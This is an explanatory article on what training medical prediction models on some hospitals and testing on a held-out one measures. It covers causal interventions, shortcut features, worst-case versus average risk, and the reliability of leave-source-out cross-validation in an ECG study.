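# Testing robustness on a held-out hospital: what training on some hospitals and testing on another measures

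## How the test works and why hospitals are treated as interventions

To test a medical prediction model on a held-out hospital, researchers train it on records from several other hospitals and measure how well it predicts for the held-out hospital's patients. The immediate purpose is to learn whether the model still works outside the hospitals its data came from. Some researchers also take the result as a measure of robustness to interventions. Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment, treatment and record-keeping, and causal theory can describe each of these differences as an intervention, meaning a change to the process that generates the data.

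Early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a typical case. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *Generalisability of deep learning-based early warning in the intensive care unit*, give the example of a hospital whose treatment pathway prescribes a specific set of tests whenever staff suspect an infection. A model trained on that hospital's records can predict sepsis well from the test orders alone, because they indicate that staff were already concerned. Suppose a second hospital runs the same tests on every patient at admission. The orders no longer distinguish the patients staff are concerned about from the rest, and the predictions get worse although the biology of sepsis is the same. Machine-learning researchers call a feature a shortcut when its link to the outcome helps prediction in the training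 hospitals but can weaken or reverse elsewhere.

Signals of this kind can be strong. *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data* compared models that predict 12-hour mortality in intensive care. A model given only the frequency of measurements and the share of missing data reached an AUROC of 0.76. (The AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance.) The measured values alone gave 0.85 and both together gave 0.86, but the difference was not statistically significant. So a model with access to both could rely heavily on staff habits or hardly at all and still score about the same on patients from the same source.

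### The protocol

The test has five steps and an optional sixth.

1. Define the environments. An environment is a source of data with its own distribution, here usually a hospital. Rockenschaub and colleagues worked with four intensive-care databases. Three come from single hospitals in the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States, while the fourth, eICU, pools 208 American hospitals. "Held-out hospital" can therefore mean a whole database.

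2. Harmonise the variables and the labels. The four databases share neither structure nor identifiers, so the team used a software package called ricu to convert them into the same 52 inputs. Labels were harder. The standard criteria for sepsis require organ dysfunction due to infection, and the team took an antibiotic plus a microbiological culture as the sign that doctors suspected an infection. Two of the databases hold little or no microbiology, and there an antibiotic alone had to do. Part of any difference between the databases is then a difference in what the word "sepsis" covers.

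3. Set one hospital aside. It has to stay out of every step that uses data, including harmless-looking ones such as rescaling. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026), a study of sepsis deaths in four patient cohorts, kept all scaling, feature ranking, fitting and tuning inside the three training cohorts. It used the labels of the fourth only for the final evaluation, apart from one diagnostic that it marked as an exception.

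4. Choose the model on the remaining hospitals. Rockenschaub and colleagues judged candidate models on randomly chosen stays from the training databases. The sepsis-mortality study also tried an inner rotation for one of its methods, leaving out each training cohort in turn to choose how strongly to penalise complicated models. That resembles the final test more closely, but with three training cohorts each inner fit has only two to learn from.

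5. Score the chosen model once on the held-out hospital. A team that sees the score, adjusts the model and scores it again is using that hospital for model selection.

6. If wanted, repeat the whole procedure so that each hospital is held out once. This is leave-one-hospital-out testing.

Competitions can enforce the fifth step because the organisers control the data. In *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020) describe a public challenge for which they released the records of 40,336 patients from two American hospital systems and kept all data from a third secret. They ran each team's chosen algorithm only once on the full hidden data. Algorithms generally did much better in the two systems that had supplied training data than in the third. Those that overfitted the shared data typically underperformed on the hidden system, particularly if they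 had encoded a hospital's data-collection practices.

Whether a model transfers to a new hospital system depends on the metric as well as the model. The ranking of the algorithms by AUROC was nearly the same in the third system as in the first two, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.95. The organisers also ranked the algorithms by a utility score they had designed, which rewards early alarms and penalises late, missed and false ones. By that score, the ranking in the third system was unrelated to the rankings in the first two (correlations of −0.03 and 0.01), although those two agreed closely with each other (0.95). This is probably because utility depends on the threshold at which an algorithm raises an alarm, while AUROC does not, and thresholds tuned to the first two systems were wrong for the third.

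The usual alternative is a random split, in which researchers pool all the patients and choose the test set at random. Every hospital then contributes to both training and test data, and the score estimates performance on new patients from the same hospitals. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026), for example, fitted a simple regression with a separate intercept for each hospital, an amount by which that hospital's outcomes run above or below the rest. In a random ten-fold split of 813 stays, each fit included patients from every training hospital, so the intercepts were available at test time. For 626 stays in 20 other hospitals, the model had no intercepts and could use only the terms common to all hospitals, so the two tests effectively scored different predictors. A neural network that has learned to recognise hospitals from their records has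 a similar problem, but nobody can see which part of it stops applying at a new hospital.

Random splits have a further weakness when patients appear in the data more than once. *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (2026) found that a model can benefit from training on a patient's other recordings, even when the test recording is new. Some intensive-care databases do not link a patient's stays, so a random split of stays can put the same person in both the training and test sets. Holding out a whole hospital mostly removes this problem, since few patients will have stayed at both that hospital and one used for training.

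The protocol above tests domain generalisation, which means predicting well in an environment from which the developers have no data. In domain adaptation, they have some data from that environment, such as unlabelled records or a small sample with known outcomes. It is easy to do adaptation by accident, since standardising laboratory values by the held-out hospital's own averages already counts, as does recalibrating the predicted risks on its outcomes. A hospital about to install a model can often collect some local data first, so adaptation may well be the more realistic test. However, it measures the model and the adjustment together, so a good result does not show how well the unadjusted model would have done. Local models, which developers train on the held-out hospital's own data as a reference for what was achievable there, belong to neither category.

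### Mechanisms and interventions

The causal reading starts from a picture of how records come about. In a structural causal model, which Sanchez, Voisey and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning for Healthcare and Precision Medicine*, introduce for medical readers, each variable $X_i$ has an assignment

$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i),$$

where $\mathrm{PA}_i$ stands for the variable's direct causes (its "parents") and $U_i$ for noise. The rule $f_i$ together with its noise is the mechanism for $X_i$. In the sepsis example, one mechanism turns an infection and a patient's general condition into organ dysfunction. Another turns organ dysfunction into a laboratory value. A third turns a doctor's suspicion and the local pathway into an order for tests. Rockenschaub and colleagues gave their models no data on medication or procedures, but they did include indicators of which values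 were missing, and through those the third mechanism stays visible.

An intervention changes one or more mechanisms. The familiar kind is deliberate, as in a randomised trial, where random assignment replaces the doctor's judgement as the mechanism that decides who gets the drug. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that the change need not be intended. The same mathematics applies when tastes drift, or when the data a model is used on differ from the carefully controlled data it was trained on. They separate hard interventions, which fix a variable at a constant, from soft ones, which alter the function or the noise, and add a category for cases where the learner does not know which mechanism has changed. Differences between hospitals are mostly soft interventions, and the learner mostly does not know which mechanisms they change.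 For example, a hospital with a different blood analyser still measures lactate, but with a different error, and the dataset seldom records this.

Sanchez and colleagues list three kinds of shift that such a model can represent: population shift (different patients), acquisition shift (different sites or scanners) and annotation shift (different people assigning the labels). The four intensive-care databases show an obvious population shift, since 72% of admissions in the Dutch database are surgical while 79% in eICU are medical. The missing microbiology also clearly acts like an annotation shift, because it changes how the label is produced. Moving from one database to another brings such changes all at once.

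The causal argument for robustness rests on the principle that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, which Schölkopf and colleagues call independent causal mechanisms. In their example, altitude affects temperature. Weather stations in Austria and Switzerland may stand at quite different altitudes, but the expected temperature at a given altitude should be about the same in both countries. The expected altitude at a given temperature does not carry over, because it depends on where each country has put its stations. Schölkopf and colleagues also hypothesize that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. Whether moving from one hospital to another is a small change in this sense is an empirical question.

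Medical models often predict a cause from its effects. A sepsis model, for example, infers the disease from test results and test orders. By Bayes' rule, the probability of sepsis given a test order depends on how common sepsis is, how often staff order the test for patients with sepsis, and how often they order it for patients without it. A hospital that changes any of these three rates can change the relation the model has learned, even if the biology stays the same.

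### Average risk and worst-case risk

Write $P_e$ for the distribution of patients' inputs $X$ and outcomes $Y$ in hospital $e$. The risk of a predictor $g$ in that hospital is its expected error there:

$$R_e(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_e}\big[\mathrm{loss}(Y, g(X))\big].$$

Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training data. Schölkopf and colleagues define out-of-distribution generalisation as low risk under a different distribution, and they treat environments (places, times, experimental conditions) as interventions on a causal model of the data. A developer who wants a single number for many hospitals can then aim at either of two quantities:

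$$R_{\text{avg}}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\,[R_e(g)], \qquad R_{\text{worst}}(g) = \max_{e\in\mathcal{P}} R_e(g).$$

Average risk requires a distribution $Q$ over the hospitals the model might meet. Worst-case risk requires a set $\mathcal{P}$ of them, which Schölkopf and colleagues define as the distributions that a stated set of interventions can produce. They also discuss new environments drawn from the same distribution as the training environments, which average risk assumes. A model can have low average risk but high worst-case risk, for example if one hospital in fifty has a scanner that ruins the predictions.

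A single held-out score estimates $R_e$ for one hospital, and does so precisely if there are enough patients. As an estimate of average risk across hospitals, it is a sample of size one, and more patients from the same hospital do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from which hospital was held out. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that one favourable external validation cannot establish that a model works, because patients and measurement procedures vary between places and change over time. For worst-case risk, the score gives a lower bound. If the hospital belongs to $\mathcal{P}$, the worst-case risk is at least as high as the risk there, apart from sampling error. The score can therefore refute a claim of robustness over $\mathcal{P}$ but cannot establish one.

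The mean over rotations is the natural estimate of average risk, provided the hospitals resemble a random draw from $Q$. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann found in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* that cross-validation over many distinct centres in eICU gave a reasonable estimate of performance in new centres. That is encouraging for new hospitals of the same sort, but it doesn't show how reliable the estimate is with only a handful of source hospitals. The mean also describes a training procedure more than a model, since each rotation fits a new model on a different set of hospitals, and the model put into use may not be one of them.

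The lowest score across rotations, which corresponds to the highest risk, comes closest to worst-case risk, but only over the hospitals in the dataset. It tends to overstate that risk because the lowest of several noisy scores is usually too low, especially when some hospitals are small. It can also understate the risk at hospitals outside the dataset, which can be worse than any in it. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that when the observed environments do not coincide with the possible ones, the additional error may be arbitrarily large.

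*Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) held out each of eight research centres in turn and scored its survival model by the C-index, a counterpart of AUROC that measures how well a model predicts the order in which events occur. Both the mean of 0.938 and the minimum of 0.904 suggest robustness. The minimum came from the largest centre, which had 794 of the 1,945 participants. Holding it out left only 1,151 for training, so the lower score may reflect the centre, the smaller training set or both. Weighting the mean by participants would give that centre 41% of the weight instead of an eighth. A second component of the system, which predicted each patient's starting level of impairment, explained 32% of the variance on average but between 3% and 62% at individual centres, so the mean alone would mislead readers at a centre where it predicts poorly.

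### From a new hospital to an intervention

*From Signals to Causes* (Das and Tan, 2026) makes the strong claim, in a list of recommendations, that "cross-dataset validation approximates interventional testing." The argument is that scanners, populations and screening policies differ between datasets, and each difference is an intervention on the data-generating process, so a model that still performs well on a new dataset has performed well under an intervention. The article is conceptual and reports no experiment testing this claim. Its theorem about representations that predict equally well in every environment assumes that environments differ only in how they acquire the signal, with the distribution of disease and its link to the outcome fixed. Hospitals seldom meet this assumption, and Das and Tan themselves count disease prevalence and follow-up policy among the things interventions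 change.

Treating hospitals as interventions is partly right, because a new hospital brings naturally occurring changes in mechanisms, which a random split never does. But the test score doesn't identify which mechanisms changed. Schölkopf and colleagues place this sort of data between passive observation and experiment, because interventions have happened but nobody knows which ones. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* illustrates this difficulty.

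That study, from 2026, held out each of five hospitals in turn and measured how closely the new patients resembled those in the training data. At Hospital 4, the conventional score suggested that the model did not transfer, but most of the drop in the score came from patients unlike those in the training data, and the error rose steeply only in the most dissimilar tenth. At Hospital 5, more of the drop remained after accounting for such patients, which suggests the model itself was less reliable than internal validation had indicated. The drop in the score alone would not have shown this difference between the two hospitals.

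In a stronger sense, "intervention" means deliberately changing something about a patient, and the test does not measure whether a model can predict the effects of doing so. *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* treats predictive generalisation and the validity of claims about interventions as separate targets of evaluation, and holds that a model should pass on the first before anyone argues for the second. A model might predict heart failure accurately in every hospital in a country and still be wrong about what would happen if a patient took up exercise. Here, robustness to interventions means only that predictions stay accurate when the mechanisms behind the data change.

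What a score on an unseen hospital measures depends on which mechanisms that hospital changes, whether the training hospitals already varied in the same ways, and how much the score would change if a different hospital were held out.

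## A worked example with invented hospitals

A model with two inputs is small enough to show by hand how the score depends on which mechanism changes. Let $Y$ be a score for how badly a patient's organs are failing, $X_1$ the severity of the infection behind it, and $X_2$ the number of laboratory tests that staff order in response. All three count from the average patient, so a negative value just means below average. In every hospital

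$$Y = X_1 + e, \qquad X_2 = aY + n,$$

where $X_1$, $e$ and $n$ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The number $a$ describes hospital practice. At $a=1$, staff order more tests when organs fail. At $a=0$, the number of tests has nothing to do with the patient's condition. A negative $a$ is odd but possible, for instance if the sickest patients move to a unit that keeps its test results in a separate system. A different $a$ amounts to a soft intervention on the mechanism for $X_2$, while the mechanism for $Y$ stays the same.

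The training data come from two hospitals, one with $a=0.9$ and one with $a=1.1$. The hospitals have the same number of patients, and enough that sampling error doesn't matter.

### The pooled fit and the causal predictor

A linear predictor $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ misses the outcome by

$$Y - w_1X_1 - w_2X_2 = (1-w_1-aw_2)X_1 + (1-aw_2)e - w_2n.$$

The three terms are independent, so the mean squared error in a hospital with strength $a$ is

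$$R_a(w_1,w_2) = (1-w_1-aw_2)^2 + (1-aw_2)^2 + w_2^2.$$

Pooled training minimises the average of this over the two training hospitals. The average of $a$ is 1 and the average of $a^2$ is 1.01, so setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$w_1 + w_2 = 1, \qquad w_1 + 3.02\,w_2 = 2.$$

The solution is $w_2 = 1/2.02 \approx 0.495$ and $w_1 \approx 0.505$. With both weights rounded to 0.5, the error in a hospital with strength $a$ becomes

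$$R_a = 0.25(1-a)^2 + (1-0.5a)^2 + 0.25.$$

We call this the shortcut model. Although $X_2$ causes nothing in this example, the model gives it weight because test orders carry information about $e$, the part of organ failure that the infection doesn't explain. The causal predictor uses only $X_1$, with weight 1. It misses by exactly $e$, so its error is 1 in every hospital, while the shortcut model's error in the training hospitals is about 0.5.

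A local model, here the best linear fit, has error $1/(1+a^2)$.

| Strength $a$ in the held-out hospital | Shortcut model | Causal predictor | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The shortcut model has the lower error whenever $R_a < 1$, which simplifies to $a^2 - 3a + 1 < 0$. That holds for $a$ between $(3-\sqrt5)/2 \approx 0.38$ and $(3+\sqrt5)/2 \approx 2.62$. If the held-out hospital's value of $a$ is in this range, a team that compares the two models there will prefer the shortcut.

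The range is lopsided because a stronger response by staff makes the test orders a cleaner signal. At $a=2$ the shortcut model's error is 0.5, the same as at $a=1$, although practice has changed a great deal. An equal change in the other direction, to $a=0$, triples the error. An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that the new hospital works like the old ones. The causal predictor also does only modestly well, as the local column shows. At $a=-1$ its error is twice that of a local model, which learns that fewer tests now indicate a sicker patient.

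The better predictor overall depends on which hospitals a developer cares about. If $a$ varies across hospitals with mean 1 and variance $v$, the shortcut model's average risk is $0.5 + 0.5v$, so the shortcut model beats the causal predictor when $v$ is below 1. When $v$ is 1, a typical hospital is as far from the training hospitals as one where test orders are unrelated to organ failure.

Which predictor has the lower worst-case error depends on which hospitals are possible. If one of them has $a=0$, the error there is $(1-w_1)^2 + 1 + w_2^2$, so no choice of weights can guarantee an error below 1, and the causal predictor is optimal. But if $a$ only ever lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the shortcut model's worst error is 0.875, so it is better by this criterion too. Schölkopf and colleagues suggest that a causal model isn't fully specified until someone states which interventions are possible,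 which in this example means stating the values $a$ can take.

### Real data inside the range

Nastl and Hardt made the same comparison in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* on 16 real prediction tasks, including sepsis, hospital mortality and length of stay in intensive care. They used existing research to decide which features cause the outcome, trained models on those features alone or on all available features, and tested both on domains left out of training. Models with all the features were more accurate on the held-out domains in every task. Their accuracy also dropped no more than the causal models' did. Where the data included features that the outcome plausibly causes, like $X_2$, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy on held-out domains.

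Some of this gap has little to do with shortcuts. The causal lists were deliberately conservative, with 5 of 7,491 features for hospital mortality and 5 of 40 for sepsis, so the causal models probably lacked many real causes. Models using a more inclusive list did better than those using the strict one, but no better than models using every feature. In the diabetes task, the domains were racial groups rather than hospitals.

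Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied to this work in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, examining three of the datasets with the largest gaps. Many non-causal features had almost the same relation to the outcome in every domain, while several features labelled causal had shifted the most. They conclude that the labels were wrong or that important causes were missing from the data. Either way, the benchmarks hardly changed the links that a causal predictor is supposed to protect against.

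They also ran a simulation with a causal feature and several non-causal ones. The model with all the features did better when the non-causal link was the same in training and test, and the causal predictor did better when they reversed the link's sign. These cases correspond to $a=1$ and $a=-1$ in the table. However, they put the non-causal features on the right-hand side of the equation that generates the outcome, so if that equation describes causes, reversing the sign changes the outcome's mechanism. Making $X_2$ an effect of $Y$ avoids this problem.

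The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but doubt that its assumptions hold in data like theirs, and in their simulations, too, causal features did better only when the shift was strong. Their results make it plausible that many real held-out domains fall in the equivalent of the range from 0.38 to 2.62, but don't show how the models with all the features would do at $a=-1$.

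### The assumptions behind the causal reading

Several things have to hold before a held-out score can count as evidence of robustness to interventions:

- The hospitals share the outcome's mechanism. Here that means $Y = X_1 + e$ everywhere, with the same distribution of $e$.
- The variables and labels mean the same thing in each hospital.
- The shift at the held-out hospital resembles the shifts the model will meet later. A good score at $a=2$ is no help to a hospital with $a=-1$.
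- Shifts of that type also occur among the training hospitals, if a training method is to learn from them. (A predictor that someone chose in advance, such as $X_1$ alone, doesn't need this.)
- No information leaks from the held-out hospital into training or model selection.

The causal predictor looks perfectly robust in the table because the example satisfies the shared-mechanism and measurement assumptions exactly. It looks less robust when those assumptions fail.

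### When the outcome's own mechanism changes

Suppose patients at the held-out hospital arrive later in their illness, so that organ failure is one unit worse at any given severity of infection. Now $Y = X_1 + e + 1$, and $a$ is still 1. The causal predictor, which is robust to any change in test ordering, misses by $e + 1$, for an error of 2. The shortcut model misses by $0.5e + 0.5 - 0.5n$, for an error of 0.75. It does better because staff respond to the extra organ failure by ordering more tests, which raises $X_2$ by one unit and the prediction by half a unit.

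The same numbers can arise without any change in how the body works. If $e$ includes an unrecorded cause such as frailty, and the new hospital's patients are frailer on average, the constant appears even though the full mechanism, including frailty, is unchanged. Machlanski and colleagues similarly note that stability is guaranteed in theory for the complete set of causes, which hospital data rarely include.

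Suppose instead that the outcome's mechanism stays the same, but the new hospital records $X_1$ with extra noise of variance 1. The causal predictor's error is again 2 and the shortcut model's is again 0.75, so nobody could tell from these two scores whether the patients or the instrument had changed.

The result is different if only the label changes. Suppose the new hospital scores organ failure one unit higher for patients in the same condition, and staff order tests based on the condition rather than the score. The causal predictor's error is still 2, but the shortcut model's error rises to 1.5 because the test orders no longer follow the change in the label.

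Subtracting each model's average error at the new hospital would remove such a constant. For the sicker patients, it would bring the causal predictor's error back to 1 and the shortcut model's to 0.5. But this adapts the models to the new hospital, and the adjusted scores would hide a real failure to transfer.

Suppose instead that the variance of $e$ halves, perhaps because the held-out hospital admits a more uniform group of patients. The causal predictor's error falls from 1 to 0.5, but only because these patients are easier to predict. Its relation to the outcome and its robustness haven't changed. This is the simplest form of the case-mix problem, and it can hide a weakened shortcut. If $a$ also falls from 1 to two thirds, the shortcut model's error is 0.5, the same as at $a=1$ with the original patients.

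Errors can therefore be unequal even when the mechanism is unchanged. Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, raise this as an objection to risk extrapolation, a training method that pushes a model towards equal loss in all environments. They point out that the error that no model can remove may differ between environments, so the right predictor need not have equal losses.

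### When invariance is the wrong aim

When a constant differs from hospital to hospital, even $X_1$ alone is no longer an invariant predictor. Slavutsky and Blei (April 2026) start from this problem in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*. They consider diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays in hospitals that apply different diagnostic criteria. Two patients with the same lungs can then get different labels. In general, no summary of the image makes the label independent of the hospital, so a method that requires such a summary has no correct solution.

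Their alternative is to model the differences between hospitals explicitly. Each hospital gets its own intercept, which the model treats as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0. Training estimates the spread of these intercepts along with the part of the predictor that all hospitals share. For a new hospital, whose intercept is unknown, the prediction averages over the possible values. The aim is low average risk rather than low worst-case risk.

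Suppose the constant varies between the invented hospitals with mean 0 and variance 1, and $a$ stays at 1. If the constant affects only how hospitals score the outcome, the causal predictor's average error is 2 and the shortcut model's is 1.5. The shortcut model's weights of 0.5 and 0.5 are also the best available, and fitting a random-intercept model would recover them. Dropping $X_2$ to achieve invariance therefore reduces accuracy, and the resulting predictor still isn't invariant.

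If the patients themselves differ, the test orders carry some information about the constant. The best weights are one third on $X_1$ and two thirds on $X_2$, with an average error of 0.67. Pooled training would reach these weights given enough hospitals, but a random-intercept model would stay near 0.5 and 0.5, with an average error of 0.75, because it attributes the differences between hospitals to the intercepts. This case violates the assumption in Slavutsky and Blei's model that the inputs carry no information about the intercept.

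In their experiments, the random-intercept model did better than pooled training and several invariance methods, including on images from held-out hospitals. They acknowledge that a single additive effect covers only some of the ways in which environments differ. For example, a change in $a$ alters the relation between test orders and outcome, which an intercept cannot represent. They also say that for the two aims to coincide, the environments must share the outcome's mechanism and the inputs must completely reveal the causal features. If the inputs are only a noisy proxy for those features, less stable information can still improve the average prediction.

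### What the training hospitals can teach

So far the causal predictor has been available for free, because the equations were known. A training method has to find it from the differences between hospitals. In the two training hospitals, the separate regressions look like this:

| Inputs | Weights at $a=0.9$ | Weights at $a=1.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $X_2$ alone | 0.69 | 0.64 |
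| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.55 and 0.50 | 0.45 and 0.50 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ alone is the same in both hospitals, so a method that searches for an invariant predictor can in principle identify it. In the last row, where the model includes both inputs, the weight on the shortcut barely changes between hospitals but the weight on the true cause does, so someone who keeps the features with stable weights would keep the wrong one. The differences are also small, between two and three standard errors with normally distributed data and a thousand patients per hospital.

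If both training hospitals had $a=1$, every row would be stable and nothing in the data would single out $X_1$. If they had $a=0.9$ and $a=-1$, plain pooled training would give weights of about 1.00 and −0.02, which is almost the causal predictor, so no special method would be necessary. A domain-generalisation method could contribute something when the differences are small, like 0.9 against 1.1, but smaller differences also give it less information to use.

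Bellot and van der Schaar state the general requirement that the type of shift in the new data must be present among the training environments. Their method penalises differences between environments in the gradient of the loss, which is how the error would respond to small changes in the model's parameters. Its guarantee covers weighted combinations of the training distributions. Some weights may be negative, so the combinations can extend a difference beyond what the training data contain. If a variable has mean 0 in one environment and mean 1 in another, the combinations include other means as well, but if both means are 0, every combination also has mean 0.

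They illustrated this with a small simulated system that included an unobserved cause. In separate runs, the two training environments differed in the mean of an observed input's noise, of the hidden cause, or of the outcome's noise. They then tested on new data with the same difference, made up to five times as large as in training. Their method's error stayed stable in all three cases, while the causal solution's error was stable only when the shift was in the observed input. So training can make a method robust even to changes in the outcome's mechanism, provided that the training data include some of those changes.

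This reassurance doesn't cover every change in hospital practice. Bellot and van der Schaar's causal model keeps the equations fixed and lets only the noise distributions differ, but $a$ is part of an equation. A hospital with $a=0$ also isn't a weighted combination of the two training hospitals. The weights would have to be 5.5 and −4.5 to bring the average strength down to 0, and they would make the average of $X_2^2$ negative, which is impossible. Bellot and van der Schaar say that the method generally offers no protection against unsuspected events.

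Their pneumonia experiment shows that accuracy can drop sharply even when the training data contain the right type of shift. They mixed X-rays from two sources so that one source supplied 90% of the pneumonia cases in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test data. Pooled training reached 91.6% accuracy on the training data but only 52.7% on the test data, where guessing gives 50%. Their method reached 63.1% on the test data, which is clearly better but hardly usable. When they instead held out whole heart-failure studies and removed patients' ages to create an unobserved cause, pooled training scored 75.4% and their method 77.6%.

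Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, give a more exact account for linear models of what happens when a new shift has no counterpart in training. In their setup, each environment adds something to the inputs, and unobserved causes may affect both the inputs and the outcome. The training data determine the causal weights only along the directions in which the training environments shifted the inputs. If later shifts stay within those directions, a predictor can be robust to them even if some causal weights remain unknown. If they go in new directions, the lowest worst-case error that any method can guarantee grows in proportion to the squared size of the new shift. When the new shift is large, it is best to ignore the inputs along the new directions.

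A few training hospitals can show a model only a few directions of shift. Three databases that differ only in the averages of their inputs show at most two, while the sepsis models of Rockenschaub and colleagues had 52 inputs. Databases also differ in how much their inputs vary, which can add directions, but a new hospital can easily shift in one that the training data never covered. Kostin and colleagues show that when the shifts are entirely new, the worst-case errors of pooled least squares and of anchor regression, a method designed for robustness to shifts, grow at the same rate. A tie between the two methods on a held-out hospital could therefore mean that the hospital shifted in a direction absent from the training data.

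They tested the idea on gene-expression data, where the shifts came from switching off known genes. Each model trained on undisturbed cells and cells with one gene switched off, and was then tested on data with a growing share of cells that had a different gene switched off. As that share rose, the existing robustness methods performed increasingly worse than a predictor that allowed for shifts in directions not seen in training. However, the theory excludes changes to the outcome's own mechanism, so it does not cover the hospital whose patients are one unit sicker.

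## Five sources of heart recordings: does the test predict performance somewhere new?

Developers usually want a held-out score to predict how well a model will do at the next hospital that installs it. With data from enough hospitals, researchers can check that prediction. They set one hospital's data aside, run the whole test on the others, and compare the predicted score with the model's actual score at the hospital they set aside.

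In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) did this with electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They combined public databases into 103,438 recordings from five sources and trained models to attach any of 17 labels to each recording. Sixteen labels are findings such as atrial fibrillation, and the other is sinus rhythm, the heart's normal rhythm.

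They compared four types of model. They based two, a transformer and a residual network, on the two best entries in a 2020 international ECG competition. Both are neural networks that take the recording itself as input. The other two, logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, used 22 features, including age, sex and measures of heart-rate variability.

### Forecasting a score and checking it

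The team set aside each of the five sources in turn and used the other four to forecast, in two ways, how well a model would score on it. For ordinary 4-fold cross-validation, they pooled the recordings from the four sources and divided them at random into four parts. They trained on three parts, scored on the fourth, and averaged the scores once each part had served as the test. Leave-source-out cross-validation worked the same way, except that each part was one whole source. They then trained a final model on all four sources and scored it on the one they had set aside. Both forecasts were for this final model, so they differed only in how the team divided the data.

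The score is the macro-AUC, which is the unweighted mean of the AUROCs for each label. The error of a forecast is $e_i = \hat{y}_i - y_i$, where $\hat{y}_i$ is the forecast and $y_i$ the actual score on source $i$. A positive error means the forecast was too optimistic. The table gives the mean of the five errors, their spread (standard deviation) and the root mean square error (RMSE), which is $\sqrt{\text{mean}^2+\text{spread}^2}$.

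| Model | 4-fold: mean error | 4-fold: spread | 4-fold: RMSE | Leave-source-out: mean error | Leave-source-out: spread | Leave-source-out: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 0.112 | 0.113 | 0.159 | −0.006 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.048 | −0.030 | 0.034 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.062 | 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost | 0.068 | 0.033 | 0.076 | 0.004 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

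Ordinary cross-validation was too optimistic for every model. Leave-source-out had mean errors much closer to zero and a lower RMSE for every model, though the two methods were nearly tied for the transformer. The pattern was the same for micro-AUC, which pools all labels before computing a single AUROC. However, an RMSE of 0.137 is still large. If the forecast for a residual network is 0.85, an actual score of 0.71 would not be very surprising.

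The team also tested the more common situation in which developers have only one source. They ran 5-fold cross-validation within that source and then scored the model on each of the others. On average, cross-validation overestimated performance on the other sources in 39 of 40 combinations of training source, model and metric. Training on more sources didn't reliably reduce the overestimate. For logistic regression and XGBoost, the average overestimate of macro-AUC was about the same with one training source as with four. For the transformer it fell from 0.060 to 0.040, and for the residual network it rose from 0.048 to 0.112.

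### How far the results support "close to zero bias"

Leinonen and colleagues conclude that leave-source-out has "close to zero bias". For the residual network, the mean error of −0.006 comes from only five errors with a spread of 0.137, so its standard error is $0.137/\sqrt5 \approx 0.06$. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.16. This includes 0.112, the mean error of ordinary cross-validation, so the residual network's result alone can't rule out that leave-source-out is just as biased as ordinary cross-validation. The other models give tighter intervals, for example −0.03 to 0.04 for XGBoost.

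But the calculation treats the five errors as independent, and they aren't, because each source serves once as the final test and also contributes to the forecasts for the other four. Suppose a model scores 0.9 at four hospitals and 0.6 at a fifth, whatever data it trains on. With the fifth hospital set aside, the forecast is 0.9, which is 0.3 too high. With any other hospital set aside, the forecast is the average of three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.6, or 0.825, which is 0.075 too low. The five errors add up to zero, even though the forecast for the fifth hospital was badly wrong.

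The same cancellation happens in general. Write $A_j(T)$ for the score on source $j$ after training on the sources in $T$. Over the full rotation of five sources, the mean error is

$$\frac15\sum_{j}\Big[\frac14\sum_{i\neq j}A_j(\text{all but } i, j) - A_j(\text{all but } j)\Big].$$

Both terms in the brackets are scores on the same source, so the difficulty of that source cancels out. This leaves the effect of training on three sources instead of four, apart from small complications such as labels that the team left out of the scoring when a source had no examples of them. The mean near zero is therefore probably more reliable than a standard error of 0.06 suggests, but it shows only that removing one training source lowered these models' scores little on average. The spread is the better guide to how wrong the forecast is likely to be at a particular hospital.

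In theory, leave-source-out forecasts should be somewhat pessimistic, because they come from models trained on one source fewer than the final model. Ordinary cross-validation also trains on less data, but using more folds mostly fixes this. With 20 folds, each model trains on 95% of the data. Leave-source-out can't have more folds than there are sources. Leinonen and colleagues warn that with only two or three hospitals, removing one could noticeably reduce accuracy. In their results, the transformer shows the clearest sign of this, with forecasts 0.030 too low on average.

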